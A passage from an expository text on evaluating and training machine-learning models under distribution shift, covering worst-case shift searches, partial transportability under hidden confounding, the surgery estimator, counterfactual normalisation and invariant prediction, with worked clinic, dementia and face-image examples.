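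The approximation can also be too low. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to x², the average squared difference after a shift of δ was δ⁴ + 4δ² + 2. The second-order approximation drops the first term, so at δ = 2 it gives 18 instead of 34. In a simulation with non-linear relationships, Thams and colleagues found that both the approximation and importance sampling tended to underestimate the risk. The approximation is exact for linear models with squared-error loss when the shift is in the mean of a normal variable that has no parents. This is the setting of anchor regression, a method for training robust linear models.

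### The face-image experiment

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. They drew a causal graph in which gender and age affect attributes such as baldness, lipstick and glasses. To produce faces with given attributes, they used an image generator trained on celebrity photographs. This let them change the attributes, generate new pictures and measure the true effect on the classifier.

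They held the proportion of men and women fixed and let the mechanisms of eight other attributes change, which gave 31 parameters. They drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each. For each set, they searched for the worst shift within a radius of 2, once with the second-order approximation and once by maximising the importance-sampling estimate.

The original accuracy was 91.2%. The shifts found with the approximation reduced it by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for those found with importance sampling. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of runs and took an average of 0.01 seconds, while importance sampling took 2.14.

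Importance sampling failed mainly when it was used to search for harmful shifts. A search over noisy estimates tends to select shifts whose estimated risk is too high by chance. The shifts selected this way had an estimated accuracy of 82.1% but a true accuracy of 88.9%. When Thams and colleagues instead used importance sampling to evaluate the shifts found with the approximation, its estimates were about as good as the approximation's own.

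They repeated the experiment with larger radii, with these average accuracies:

| Radius | Approximation's shift: true | Approximation's shift: second-order estimate | Approximation's shift: importance-sampling estimate | Importance sampling's shift: true | Importance sampling's shift: its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
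| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

At a radius of 8, the approximation found shifts that reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points, but importance sampling now found slightly more damaging ones. The most reliable procedure was to find a shift with the approximation and evaluate it with importance sampling, which kept the average estimate within 2.3 points of the truth at every radius. This procedure may still miss the worst shift, so for a large radius it makes sense to run both searches and evaluate the results on records that neither of them used.

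The individual changes at a radius of 2 were not extreme. In one typical result, the probability of baldness rose from 4.7% to 10.9% among older women and fell from 37.8% to 21.4% among young men. The probability that a young woman wore lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. Together with smaller changes to other attributes, these changes reduced accuracy by 3.8 points, more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. A developer could infer that the classifier relies on hair and lipstick, and look for training images that break those associations.

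The experiment is good evidence that the search works when the graph is correct and every changing attribute is known. It can't show how often those conditions hold, because the researchers chose the graph and generated the images themselves.

### How large a shift to allow

Thams and colleagues propose setting the limits in consultation with experts on the domain. The analyst finds a worst case and shows the experts what it would mean in practice. If they consider it unrealistic, the analyst tightens the limits and searches again. Thams and colleagues give an example based on the clinic:

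1. With no limits, the worst policy is again to test only the healthy, with an accuracy of about 15%.
2. The analyst then limits the additional change for sick patients to between −1 and 1 but leaves the general level of testing free. The worst policy is to test nobody, with an accuracy of 50%.
3. Finally, the analyst allows only uniform shifts that lower the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points, which means a d of at least −1.05. The worst-case accuracy is now 69%.

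Each round makes the result look better, so there is a risk of stopping once it is acceptable. Thams and colleagues recommend showing the experts both the shift and its estimated loss, but it may be safer to show them the shift alone until they have agreed on the limits. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026), which concerns prediction sets when the distribution of a continuous outcome changes, similarly requires the analyst to fix the range of shifts before seeing the calibration and test data. Its guarantees do not cover a range chosen after checking the results. It also treats the claim that the range contains the true shift as an assumption, which a flexible formula does not make true.

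Limits can also come from past variation. According to *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, methods for linear models often set the limit to a multiple of the shifts seen between training environments. This is reasonable only if future sites will differ in the same ways as past ones.

The limits can also vary between variables. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) bases them on an interval for each numerical input and the probability that the input's shift will stay within it, which can come from historical data or from experts. It assumes that shifts follow a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. If clinicians are 90% sure that an input will shift by less than one unit, this implies a 1% chance of a shift of more than two. The paper trains a robust model rather than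 evaluating a fixed one, but the same kind of intervals and probabilities would help someone choose limits for an evaluation.

A radius is hard to interpret without knowing the parameters it applies to. A uniform shift of 1 at the clinic has length 1 if the formula has one parameter, but length 1.41 if it has separate parameters for sick and healthy patients, because both change by 1. In the face experiment, a radius of 2 spread evenly over 31 parameters would change each by only 0.36. An analyst should therefore report the resulting probabilities alongside the radius.

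The radius can also affect which model looks better. Thams and colleagues compared a model that used age, test orders and test results with an age-only model, whose loss does not depend on testing policy. The full model had the lower worst-case loss for uniform shifts of up to 1.5 in either direction, and the age-only model was better only after a large fall in testing.

### Starting from the damage

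As with the certificate of robustness, the analyst can start from an unacceptable level of harm instead of a radius and look for the smallest shift that causes it. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) does this for shifts that change the mix of records, corrupt their values, or both. In one illustration, the method searches for the nearest distribution that raises a classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as more intuitive than worst-case risk because the analyst doesn't have to choose the size of the uncertainty set in advance.

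Suppose the clinic needs an accuracy of at least 0.6. When the testing rates for sick and healthy patients can change separately, the shortest shift that reduces accuracy to this level is about 1.12 long. Doctors then test 52% of the sick and 41% of the healthy. If only uniform shifts are allowed, d must fall to about −2.1, where doctors test 25% of the sick and 4% of the healthy. The worst-subsample method produced a third result for the same threshold, 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, because it measures the size of a change differently.

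Which change is "smallest" depends on which changes are permitted and how the analyst measures them. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) makes this point about hypothesis testing, defining a stability radius as the smallest declared change that reverses a conclusion. The measure of distance is part of the scientific specification, and the radius does not indicate how likely a harmful change is.

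### Leaving out the shift that happens

Thams and colleagues warn that worst-case evaluation can create false confidence if the specified shifts leave out important changes. In their clinic example, the worst-case accuracy within the final limits is 69%, but accuracy is 54% in the clinic where doctors test 36% of patients regardless of disease. The overall testing rate there is only 14 percentage points lower, well within the 20-point limit. The limits still exclude this clinic because they only allow testing to change in the same direction for everyone, and here it falls for the sick and rises for the healthy.

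A set that covers one mechanism can also miss failures caused by another. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studied models that outline structures in medical images. In one experiment, differences in how people annotated the images contributed two to three times as much to the performance change as differences in how the images were acquired. In another, acquisition mattered more. A stress test of scanners alone would have missed the main problem in the first experiment. The experiments were designed to isolate individual mechanisms, so they don't show which source of failure is more common in hospitals.

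The same change in an input can have different causes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares a model's inputs. They reproduce an observed shift on older data with known outcomes to estimate how well the model is currently performing. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

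If the developer already knows where the model will go and has input data from there, they may not need to search over hypothetical sites. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate risk for a single target population. They correct for differences in inputs and for *selective labels*, where past decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. On a database of intensive care records, their estimates were closer to the true risk than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. But their method assumes covariate shift, so it would not cover a change in test ordering.

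Instead of choosing a shift function, an analyst can represent the plausible test distributions with a class of causal models. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) searches such a class with mathematical programming. It evaluates policies for choosing actions, such as treatments, instead of predictions. The analyst still has to decide which causal models to include.

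### Changes that need labels of their own

The search can only change recorded variables. In the face experiment, the validation data included each face's attributes, although the classifier received only the image. The method can therefore make baldness more common among older women, but it cannot change what a bald head looks like in a picture. It would miss a shift caused by a new camera, which could alter every image without changing any recorded attribute.

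Like the worst-subsample method, a parametric shift cannot create cases that the original mechanism never produces. If doctors at the first clinic never tested healthy patients, the log-odds of testing a healthy patient would be minus infinity, and adding any finite δ would not change that.

Image generators can simulate how known changes would affect images. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used causal generative models to show how a patient's image might have looked with another scanner or a different recorded sex, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. They tested this on chest X-rays and mammograms with three model architectures. The altered images predicted performance on real shifted data substantially better than standard image distortions did, including the direction and relative size of the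 changes in performance. Comparing predictions with real data is a stronger test than a simulation in which the same generator produces both the predictions and the data used to check them. The developer still has to choose which attributes to alter, and the generator has to learn their effects from data.

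## What can be said when variables are unmeasured or the graph is uncertain?

Reweighting a hospital's records can only adjust for what the hospital recorded. If doctors chose whom to test partly by how ill patients looked, and nobody wrote that down, the records do not determine how a model would perform under another testing policy. The graph may also be wrong, and then the estimated worst case is wrong even if the calculation is done correctly.

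### Hidden causes

In the catheter example, severe illness made both catheters and infections more likely. Suppose hospital A does not record severity. Hospital C has the same kinds of patient and the same risks, but gives everyone a catheter. At A, 24% of patients had a catheter, and 30% of those, or 7.2% of all patients, developed an infection. The 30% infection rate does not apply to C, because severely ill patients are over-represented among A's catheter patients.

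A's records still limit what the rate at C can be. They show what happened to the 76% of patients who had no catheter, but not what would have happened with one. Anywhere from none to all of them might have developed an infection, so the rate at C lies between 7.2% and 7.2% + 76% = 83.2%. A model trained at A predicts "no infection" for every patient with a catheter, so its error rate at C equals the infection rate and could be as high as 83.2%. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%, but calculating it requires knowing about severity.

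More records from A would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of A's patients without a catheter, but records from a hospital with a different policy could. Suppose hospital D also has the same patients and risks, but gives catheters to 80% of the severely ill and 70% of the others. Then 71% of its patients have a catheter, and 17.4% have both a catheter and an infection. The rate at C must therefore lie between 17.4% and 17.4% + 29% = 46.4%. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect *partially transportable* when the data and the graph limit it to a range narrower than 0 to 1, as they do here.

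If C might have more severely ill patients, the graph needs a shift node pointing at infection, and the records from A and D no longer limit the rate at all. In a graph called the "s-bow arc", X causes Y, the two share a hidden cause, and a shift node points at Y. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) proves that the effect of X on Y is not transportable in this graph, and describes it as the simplest such case.

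Experiments can sometimes restore an exact answer. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example that combines observational data from one environment with experimental data from another. The mechanism of a variable C is different in the second environment, but this does not affect the experimental results because the experimenters set C themselves. The observations from the first environment supply the missing mechanism, and the two sources together determine the effect in the target.

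With continuous variables, hidden confounding can leave the risk with no upper limit. Suppose X has variance 1 in training, and the best linear prediction is Y = X, with a squared-error risk of 1. If X causes the whole association, moving the mean of X by 3 leaves the risk at 1. If a hidden variable causes the whole association, Y does not move with X, every prediction is 3 too high on average, and the risk is 1 + 3² = 10. In general, if X has an effect β on Y and a hidden variable accounts for the rest, the risk is

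1 + 9(1 − β)²

Every value of β fits the training data equally well, so the worst-case risk is infinite unless outside knowledge limits β. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* assumes such a limit. If β lies between −2 and 2, the worst-case risk is 82 for the fitted model and 38 for a model that ignores X.

The paper includes a test on single cells, in which the researchers predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three others that were strongly correlated with it. They trained on unperturbed cells and cells in which one of the three input genes had been knocked out. Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test cells had the same knockout. As more test cells had a different knockout, these methods fell further behind one that allowed for shifts in new directions.

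### Partial transportability

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to other graphs and any number of sources. The analyst supplies data from the source environments, a graph with shift nodes for each source, and a classifier h with a loss function. The method searches for the highest risk h could have in any target environment consistent with the data and the graph.

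Hidden variables could take any form, so there are infinitely many causal models to consider, but a finite description is enough when the observed variables are discrete. A *response type* is a rule that gives a variable's value for every combination of its parents' values. If X and Y are binary and X causes Y, then X has two types, 0 and 1. Y has four: always 0, always 1, the same as X, and the opposite of X. A *canonical model* assigns a probability to each of the eight combinations of types. Hidden confounding appears as a correlation between the type of X and the type of Y.

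Let N_i be the canonical model for source i, N* the one for the target, and r_V the response type of variable V. The bound is

q_max = max E_N*[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

where the maximum is over all canonical models that satisfy two conditions:

- each N_i reproduces the distribution observed at source i;
- N_i and N* give r_V the same distribution whenever source i has no shift node pointing at V.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this bound is *tight*, meaning that no smaller number would be valid for every target that fits the inputs. The shift nodes specify which mechanisms may change but not by how much. For the clinic, with a shift node pointing at test orders, the worst target is again the policy of testing only healthy patients, under which the error rate is 84.6%.

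The number of response types grows very fast. A binary variable with k binary parents has 2^(2^k) of them, which is 16 for two parents, 256 for three and over four billion for five. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore use neural networks, in a procedure called *Neural-TR*:

1. Divide the relevant variables into groups linked by hidden common causes.
2. If some source has no shift node pointing into a group, estimate that group's mechanisms from the source's data and hold them fixed.
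3. Represent each remaining mechanism with a neural network, using the same network in any two environments that share the mechanism.
4. Adjust the networks to raise the risk of h in the target, with a penalty for fitting the source data badly.

Their training method, *Causal Robust Optimization* (CRO), alternates between this search and retraining. Neural-TR finds a target where the current classifier does badly and generates data from that target. CRO adds the data to those from earlier targets and retrains the classifier to minimise its highest risk across all of them. It stops when the classifier's risk on the next target is hardly higher than on those already collected. With enough data and a successful search at each step, the final classifier has nearly the lowest worst-case risk achievable with its inputs.

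### The experiments and a check by hand

Jalaldoust and colleagues tested both procedures on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to predict whether a digit is five or more. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of images from one source and 80% from the other, and a shift node allowed this association to change in the target. Neural-TR gave these worst-case error rates:

| Training method | Worst-case error |
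|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled sources | 95% |
| Minimising the highest risk among the sources | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Training on grey-scale images | 25% |
| CRO | 25% |

CRO needed only a few rounds. The first retrained classifier relied on colour and was wrong almost every time when the search reversed the association. The next was trained on data with both associations, so colour no longer helped, and it learned to use the digit's shape. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that the comparison with the other methods is uneven, because only CRO received a graph showing that colour might change.

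They also simulated data on Alzheimer's disease in which the mechanism for blood pressure could differ at a new hospital. Predictors that used blood pressure did no better than chance in the worst case, whether or not they also used treatments for hypertension and depression. A predictor based only on a symptom of the disease did better, because the mechanism producing the symptom was stable.

Some of the simulated figures appear too low. In one example, a variable Z copies the outcome Y 90% of the time and otherwise copies another variable, W. The paper gives a worst-case error of 5% for predicting Y from Z. But the assumptions allow a target distribution where W is almost always the opposite of Y, and the error there is close to 10%.

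The gap is much larger in an example with two binary variables, X and Y, and a hidden common cause. The target shares the mechanism of Y with one source and the mechanism of X with another. The classifier predicts the opposite of X. The paper reports a worst-case error of 18% for it, but solving the paper's optimisation problem by hand gives 95.75%.

We can check this with one example population. In the first source, 72.25% of cases have X = 1 and Y = 0, 18.25% have X = 0 and Y = 1, and the other 9.5% have X equal to Y, split evenly between 0 and 1. These figures fit a population in which Y is always 0 for the first group, always 1 for the second and always equal to X for the third. In the second source, X is 1 in 14% of cases, so the same must be true of the target. If those cases all come from the "always 1" group, the rest of that group, 4.25% of the population, has X = 0 and Y = 1. X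 equals Y for everyone else, so the classifier is wrong 95.75% of the time.

This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the true maximum. Neural-TR searches for that maximum by gradient ascent, and if the search stops before reaching it, the reported risk will be too low. Jalaldoust and colleagues obtained similar figures by sampling causal models at random, but random samples can also miss extreme cases. A developer who uses the method as a safety guarantee should solve small problems exactly and treat the result of a neural search as a risk the model could reach, not as an upper bound.

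### A missing arrow or shift node

Even an exact solution depends on the graph being correct. In the dementia example, a model that used only the biomarker passed the stability test because the graph had no arrow from donepezil to severe dementia. Suppose the drug does delay severe symptoms. Among patients with a high biomarker level, 30% of those who take the drug and 60% of those who don't will have severe dementia within two years. At the original clinic, 80% of these patients take it, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 36%. The model predicts "not severe" for all of them and is wrong 36% of the time.

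Under the graph without the arrow, prescribing habits cannot affect this error rate, so the worst-case error under any prescribing policy is also 36%. But the actual error would be 60% at a clinic that prescribes the drug to nobody.

A missing shift node can have a similar effect. At the laboratory-test clinic, suppose the worst policy that the analyst considers plausible is to test 50% of the sick and 12% of the healthy, which gives an accuracy of 0.692. The graph has no shift node pointing at disease, so the calculation holds prevalence at 50%. If prevalence at the new clinic is 80%, accuracy is

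0.8 × 0.50 × 0.933 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.12 × 0.691) ≈ 0.557

The rise in prevalence alone would reduce accuracy by about four percentage points, and the change in testing alone by about six. Together they reduce it by 19, because the new clinic has more sick patients and the new policy leaves more of them untested. Checking either mechanism alone would therefore miss most of the harm.

### What data can test

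Researchers can test the independences that a graph implies. If smoking and weight loss are related among patients with the same cancer status, the lung cancer graph is missing an arrow or a hidden cause, or the records of cancer are too crude.

Many mistakes in a graph cannot be detected this way. In the dementia graph, neurodegeneration is unobserved and its form is unrestricted, so it could produce any joint distribution of donepezil, the biomarker and dementia. The graph therefore fits records from one clinic equally well with or without the arrow from donepezil to dementia.

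Data from several sites allow further tests. The graph without that arrow implies that patients with the same biomarker level have the same risk at every clinic, whatever its prescribing policy. If their risk were 36% at one clinic and 60% at another with a different policy, this graph would be wrong.

These tests can miss moderate differences. With 1,000 patients at each of two clinics and a prevalence near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in prevalence extends about 4.4 percentage points either way. The tests also need outcomes from both clinics, and a new clinic usually can't supply its own before deployment.

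Some graphs imply the same independences, so independence tests on data from one environment cannot tell them apart. Such graphs are called *Markov equivalent*. Without hidden variables, two graphs are Markov equivalent when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among those whose parents are not joined to each other. Markov equivalent graphs can imply very different worst-case risks. Suppose X and Y are binary, each takes its two values equally often, and they agree 90% of the time. A model predicts that Y equals X, and a shift node points at X. If X causes Y, the model's error stays at 10% however the distribution of X changes. If Y causes X, the shift could make X always the opposite of Y, which would raise the error to 100%.

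### Working with several graphs

One response is to calculate the worst case for every graph that fits the data and report the highest. In the example with X and Y, that would be 100% until someone established the direction of the arrow. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest a similar approach in their paper on stable distributions. They propose learning a class of equivalent graphs from data and seeing how much the solution varies across it. With k undirected connections, there are at most 2^k graphs to check, and usually fewer, because some combinations of directions create a cycle or a new collider. Jalaldoust and colleagues leave extending their bounds to partly known graphs for future work.

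Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, searched over graphs to test whether common advice for making models fairer still holds when the data come from a slightly different process. Their program learns a graph from a dataset, generates new datasets from pairs of similar graphs, trains a model on each dataset and compares the models' fairness. If the difference is small, the program alters the most promising graph and tries again until it finds a large difference or runs out of time.

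For the Adult Census dataset, which people use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the discovery algorithm left two connections undirected, including the one between gender and occupation. Monjezi and colleagues compared two of the resulting graphs, measuring unfairness as the gap between groups in how often the model correctly identifies high earners.

- With an arrow from gender to occupation, removing hours worked and marital status from the inputs increased the gap by 0.15, while removing some other inputs reduced it by up to 0.13.
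- With the arrow reversed, removing inputs reduced the gap in every case they tried, by up to 0.13.

The direction of the arrow may not fully explain the differences. Two equivalent graphs can represent the same distributions, so perfectly fitted versions of both would generate the same data. The differences must come partly from the linear models Monjezi and colleagues used to connect the variables, or from sampling. A developer could run a similar search with worst-case risk in place of fairness, but would need to apply the same shift to each graph and check that the unshifted versions gave the same results. Even then, finding no problem would not prove that none exists.

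Standard discovery algorithms assume that no common cause is missing from the data, and that variables appear independent only when the graph implies it. When these assumptions fail, the correct graph may not be among the candidates, and the highest worst case across the candidates can still be too low.

### Inferring stability without a graph

Methods that search data from several sites for stable predictors don't need a graph, but they still depend on assumptions about the process behind the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that these methods usually require the mechanism of Y to be the same everywhere and at least one set of inputs to give a stable prediction. Methods that also try to identify the causes of Y generally assume that no variables are unobserved.

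Such methods can also miss knowledge that transfers from source to target. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with digits from 0 to 9. Y is X₁ − X₂ plus noise at the source and X₃ − X₂ plus noise at the target, both modulo 10. No subset of the inputs predicts Y in the same way in both environments. But someone who knew that Y comes from the same noisy subtraction in both, and which inputs it uses at the target, could learn the rule at the source and apply it without any target data.

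When the graph is unknown, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose building many candidate predictors from source data and choosing among them with a small labelled sample from the target. For a target process of a given size, the extra error from choosing shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of target records. Their guarantees assume no hidden confounders. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) addresses the related problem of transferring a causal effect. It uses a Bayesian search for a set of covariates that both controls for confounding and accounts for differences between environments.

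### Changes that are hard to draw

A broader objection is that many important changes are organisational or cultural and are hard to describe formally. A hospital merger may change who makes decisions, how much time staff have and what they write down. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the origins of some shifts are unknown or undocumented. They also mention that language models trained on Western medical data can fail where people describe symptoms in a local dialect or culturally different ways.

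A shift node can represent a change without specifying its cause. Staff shortages, fear of lawsuits and a new head of department could all affect how doctors order tests. If they affect the data only in this way, a single shift node pointing at test orders covers all of them, and the analyst doesn't need to model the causes themselves.

The objection is stronger when a change affects many mechanisms at once. The analyst could honestly mark all of them, but the worst case might then be too high to be useful. The objection is also stronger when a variable's meaning changes. Two communities might use the same word for different kinds of pain, and a node labelled "reported pain" would hide the difference unless the analyst separated what patients feel from how they describe it.

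A graph too uncertain to support a numerical bound may still be enough for a developer to choose which inputs to examine and which sites to include in a test. For example, a developer who knows only that clinics prescribe donepezil differently has a reason to consider the biomarker as an input before considering the prescription, and to ask whether the drug affects the outcome.

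## What can be done about a foreseen shift, and what does it cost?

A developer who expects other clinics to order tests differently can train the model so that its predictions do not depend on the ordering policy. This lowers accuracy at the original clinic, where a test order is good evidence of disease. In the 2022 version of their framework, Subbaswamy and colleagues sort such methods into three levels by how precisely they remove an unstable arrow from the graph. Level 1 methods drop inputs, level 2 methods predict from an interventional distribution, and level 3 methods predict from counterfactual values, such as the blood pressure a patient would have had without a drug.

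The observational, interventional and counterfactual levels are nested, so any stable distribution at one level has an equivalent at the next. If no set of inputs gives a stable prediction, an interventional or counterfactual distribution still might, but estimating it takes stronger assumptions.

### Dropping inputs

A developer can always fit a level 1 model, because P(Y | Z) is an ordinary conditional distribution. But dropping an input also discards any stable information it carried. In the meningitis example, dropping both beta blockers and blood pressure leaves a model that gives every patient the average risk, even though meningitis lowers blood pressure in the same way at every hospital.

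### The surgery estimator

The *surgery estimator*, which Subbaswamy and colleagues introduced in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, keeps the information in blood pressure. It predicts as if someone had set each mutable variable to its observed value, which removes every arrow into that variable. For meningitis M, blood pressure B and beta blockers D, the prediction is

P(M | B, do(D)) ∝ P(M) P(B | M, D)

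where ∝ means "proportional to". The prescribing policy does not appear in the formula. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of patients have meningitis and that low blood pressure has these probabilities:

| | Not on beta blockers | On beta blockers |
|---|---|---|
| No meningitis | 10% | 40% |
| Meningitis | 60% | 80% |

For a patient with low blood pressure who takes beta blockers, the odds of meningitis are (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.22, or a risk of 18%. Without the drug, the risk would be 40%. The model still uses the drug, but only as an alternative explanation for low blood pressure.

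Suppose 20% of the patients on beta blockers at the training hospital have meningitis, because many of them smoke. An ordinary model would estimate the same patient's risk at 33%, which is correct for that hospital. The 18% figure is correct for a hospital where prescribing is unrelated to smoking.

The hospital can estimate both factors in the formula from its records because smoking affects blood pressure only through meningitis and beta blockers. If smoking also affected blood pressure directly, the hospital could not use its records to separate smoking's effect from the drug's, and the interventional distribution would be unidentifiable.

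In larger graphs, the method searches for a distribution that the records do identify:

1. List the mutable variables.
2. For each subset of the other inputs, use a standard algorithm to check whether the graph and the training distribution determine the interventional distribution.
3. Fit the distributions that pass, and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data from the training site.

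Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every predictor this search returns is stable, and that if the search returns nothing, no stable predictor of this kind exists. Both results assume a correct graph. The number of subsets doubles with each additional input.

The search can return a predictor even when the mechanism of Y changes, a case that no choice of inputs can handle. In the meningitis example, it would drop P(M) and use P(B | M, D) alone, which amounts to assuming that half of all patients have meningitis. The patient with an 18% risk would then get a prediction of 67%. That prediction is the same at every hospital but far too high wherever meningitis is rare.

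### The clinic with the ordering arrow cut

For the laboratory-test clinic, the surgery estimator is P(Y | L, do(O)) ∝ P(Y) P(L | O, Y). One way to fit it is to weight each training patient by 1/P(O | Y). Among 1,000 patients, the 366 tested sick patients then count as 500, and so do the 134 untested sick patients. The tested and untested healthy groups also each count as 500, so a test order is no longer evidence of disease.

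The log-odds of disease for a tested patient change from 1 + L to L, so the model classifies a tested patient as sick if L exceeds 0. For an untested patient the probability is 50%, so the model's prediction is random. The model correctly classifies Φ(0.5) ≈ 69.1% of tested patients and half of the untested ones. If doctors test a proportion t of all patients, its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.191t.

| Ordering policy | Original model | Ordering arrow cut |
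|---|---|---|
| Same as at the training site | 0.748 | 0.596 |
| Test 36% of the sick and of the healthy | 0.544 | 0.569 |
| Test everyone | 0.621 | 0.691 |
| Test nobody | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Test only the healthy | 0.154 | 0.596 |

P(Y | L, do(O)) is the same under all of these policies, but the accuracy of the model based on it ranges from 0.500 to 0.691. Stability means that a patient with a given test result gets the same prediction everywhere, but the number of patients who have a result can still vary. In the 2019 version of the framework, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable predictor has the same squared error in every environment, but only for linear models whose variables are normally distributed with mean zero.

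Guessing at random for untested patients also matters, because classifying them all as healthy, as the original model does, would let the ordering policy affect the error rate again. Accuracy would then be 0.711 at the training site but only 0.346 where doctors test only healthy patients.

Cutting the arrow lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points at the training site. At a prevalence of 50%, the original model is more accurate wherever doctors test sick patients at least 1.19 times as often as healthy ones. Doctors usually order tests because they suspect disease, so many real clinics would probably meet that condition. A developer might reasonably keep the original model and check the test-ordering rates at each new clinic, unless a failure like the one in the last row would be intolerable.

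### Counterfactual normalisation

Instead of dropping blood pressure, a developer can adjust it for the drug. Subbaswamy and Saria call this *counterfactual normalisation*. Suppose that, in the training data,

B = 120 − 30M − 15D + noise

A patient on beta blockers with a blood pressure reading of 95 gets an adjusted value of 110, an estimate of what the reading would have been without the drug. The model then predicts meningitis from the adjusted value alone. This method carries over to a new hospital because beta blockers have the same effect on blood pressure there, even if doctors prescribe them differently.

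The method first removes every input with an active unstable path to the outcome, then checks whether each one can be brought back. An input can return in adjusted form if all its unstable paths begin with arrows from recorded parents, because the analyst can subtract the effects of those parents. An unstable path that begins with an arrow from the input to one of its effects would remain after the subtraction.

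The subtraction assumes that effects are additive, meaning that the drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount whether or not the patient has meningitis. Under that assumption, counterfactual normalisation and the surgery estimator use the same information in this graph.

Counterfactuals can in principle preserve more stable relationships than an intervention does. Suppose a hidden variable affects both Y and an input X, and Y also affects X through an unstable arrow. The intervention do(X) removes both arrows into X, including the stable one from the hidden variable. Using the counterfactual value of X with Y set to zero removes only the unstable arrow. This advantage is not always usable, because computing that value for a new patient requires knowing the outcome you are trying to predict and the strength of the unstable arrow at the new site.

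Subbaswamy and Saria simulated two hospitals where a chronic condition had opposite associations with the disease. They measured performance with AUROC:

| Inputs to the model | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted value only | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adjusted value and original inputs | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Adding the adjusted value without removing the unstable inputs gave only part of the benefit. When Subbaswamy and Saria added enough noise to the adjusted values, the method did worse at the new hospital than a model that used the unstable inputs.

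They then tried it on hospital records from 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had sepsis involving a blood-clotting problem. They adjusted one input, a measure of clotting, to remove the effects of treatments, existing conditions and age. To create a shift, they discarded 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more cases with fewer false alarms. On data with the same selection, the ordinary model scored 0.45 and the adjusted model 0.38. On data without it, the ordinary model fell to 0.24 and the adjusted model to 0.30.

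The result supports the method, but the researchers created the shift themselves and knew which patients it affected. Sepsis was also rarer in the unselected data, at 1.4% instead of 2%, which tends to lower this measure for any model.

### Stable models and the lowest worst-case risk

A stable model is not always the one with the lowest worst-case risk. The 2022 version of the framework gives a small example in which Y is a fair coin flip and W equals Y with a probability α that varies between environments. Z is always 1 when W and Y differ, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when they are equal.

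If Z = 0, W must equal Y. If Z = 1, the surgery estimator gives a probability of 1/3 that they are equal. Its average squared error is (1 + α)/9, which ranges from 0.111 to 0.222. A model that gives a probability of 0.414 instead of 1/3 has an error of 0.172 for every α. This model has the lower worst-case risk, but the surgery estimator has the lower error when α is below about 0.54.

The model with constant error is the best predictor for α ≈ 0.586, the environment where prediction is hardest. Subbaswamy and colleagues classify this model as level 3 because it replaces the mechanism of W with a chosen one rather than deleting that mechanism. To find such models, they alternate between searching for the mechanism that most increases the model's loss and retraining the model under that mechanism. The theory requires a bounded loss, such as squared error on probabilities, and the resulting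 model depends on the choice of loss.

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared the three levels by reweighting emergency department records to imitate 100 policies for ordering lactate tests. When sepsis raised the log-odds of a test by less than 1, all the stable models had lower squared error than an unconstrained model. The model trained for the worst case had nearly constant error, but its worst-case error was only slightly lower than the surgery estimator's. The surgery estimator improved noticeably when doctors were more likely to test patients with sepsis, and it was better under logarithmic loss. They conclude that the surgery estimator might be preferable on average for these data.

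### Invariant prediction from several environments

*Invariant prediction* uses labelled data from several environments instead of a graph. The analyst tries different sets of inputs, tests whether P(Y | inputs) differs between environments, and discards the sets for which it does. The final model uses the remaining set that predicts Y most accurately.

Suppose the analyst has large samples from two clinics with different ordering policies. Every set of inputs that contains the test order or result fails, so the model has no inputs left, as the graph would imply. If the two clinics have the same policy, every set passes and the analyst keeps both inputs. The model would then be as vulnerable at a third clinic as the original model.

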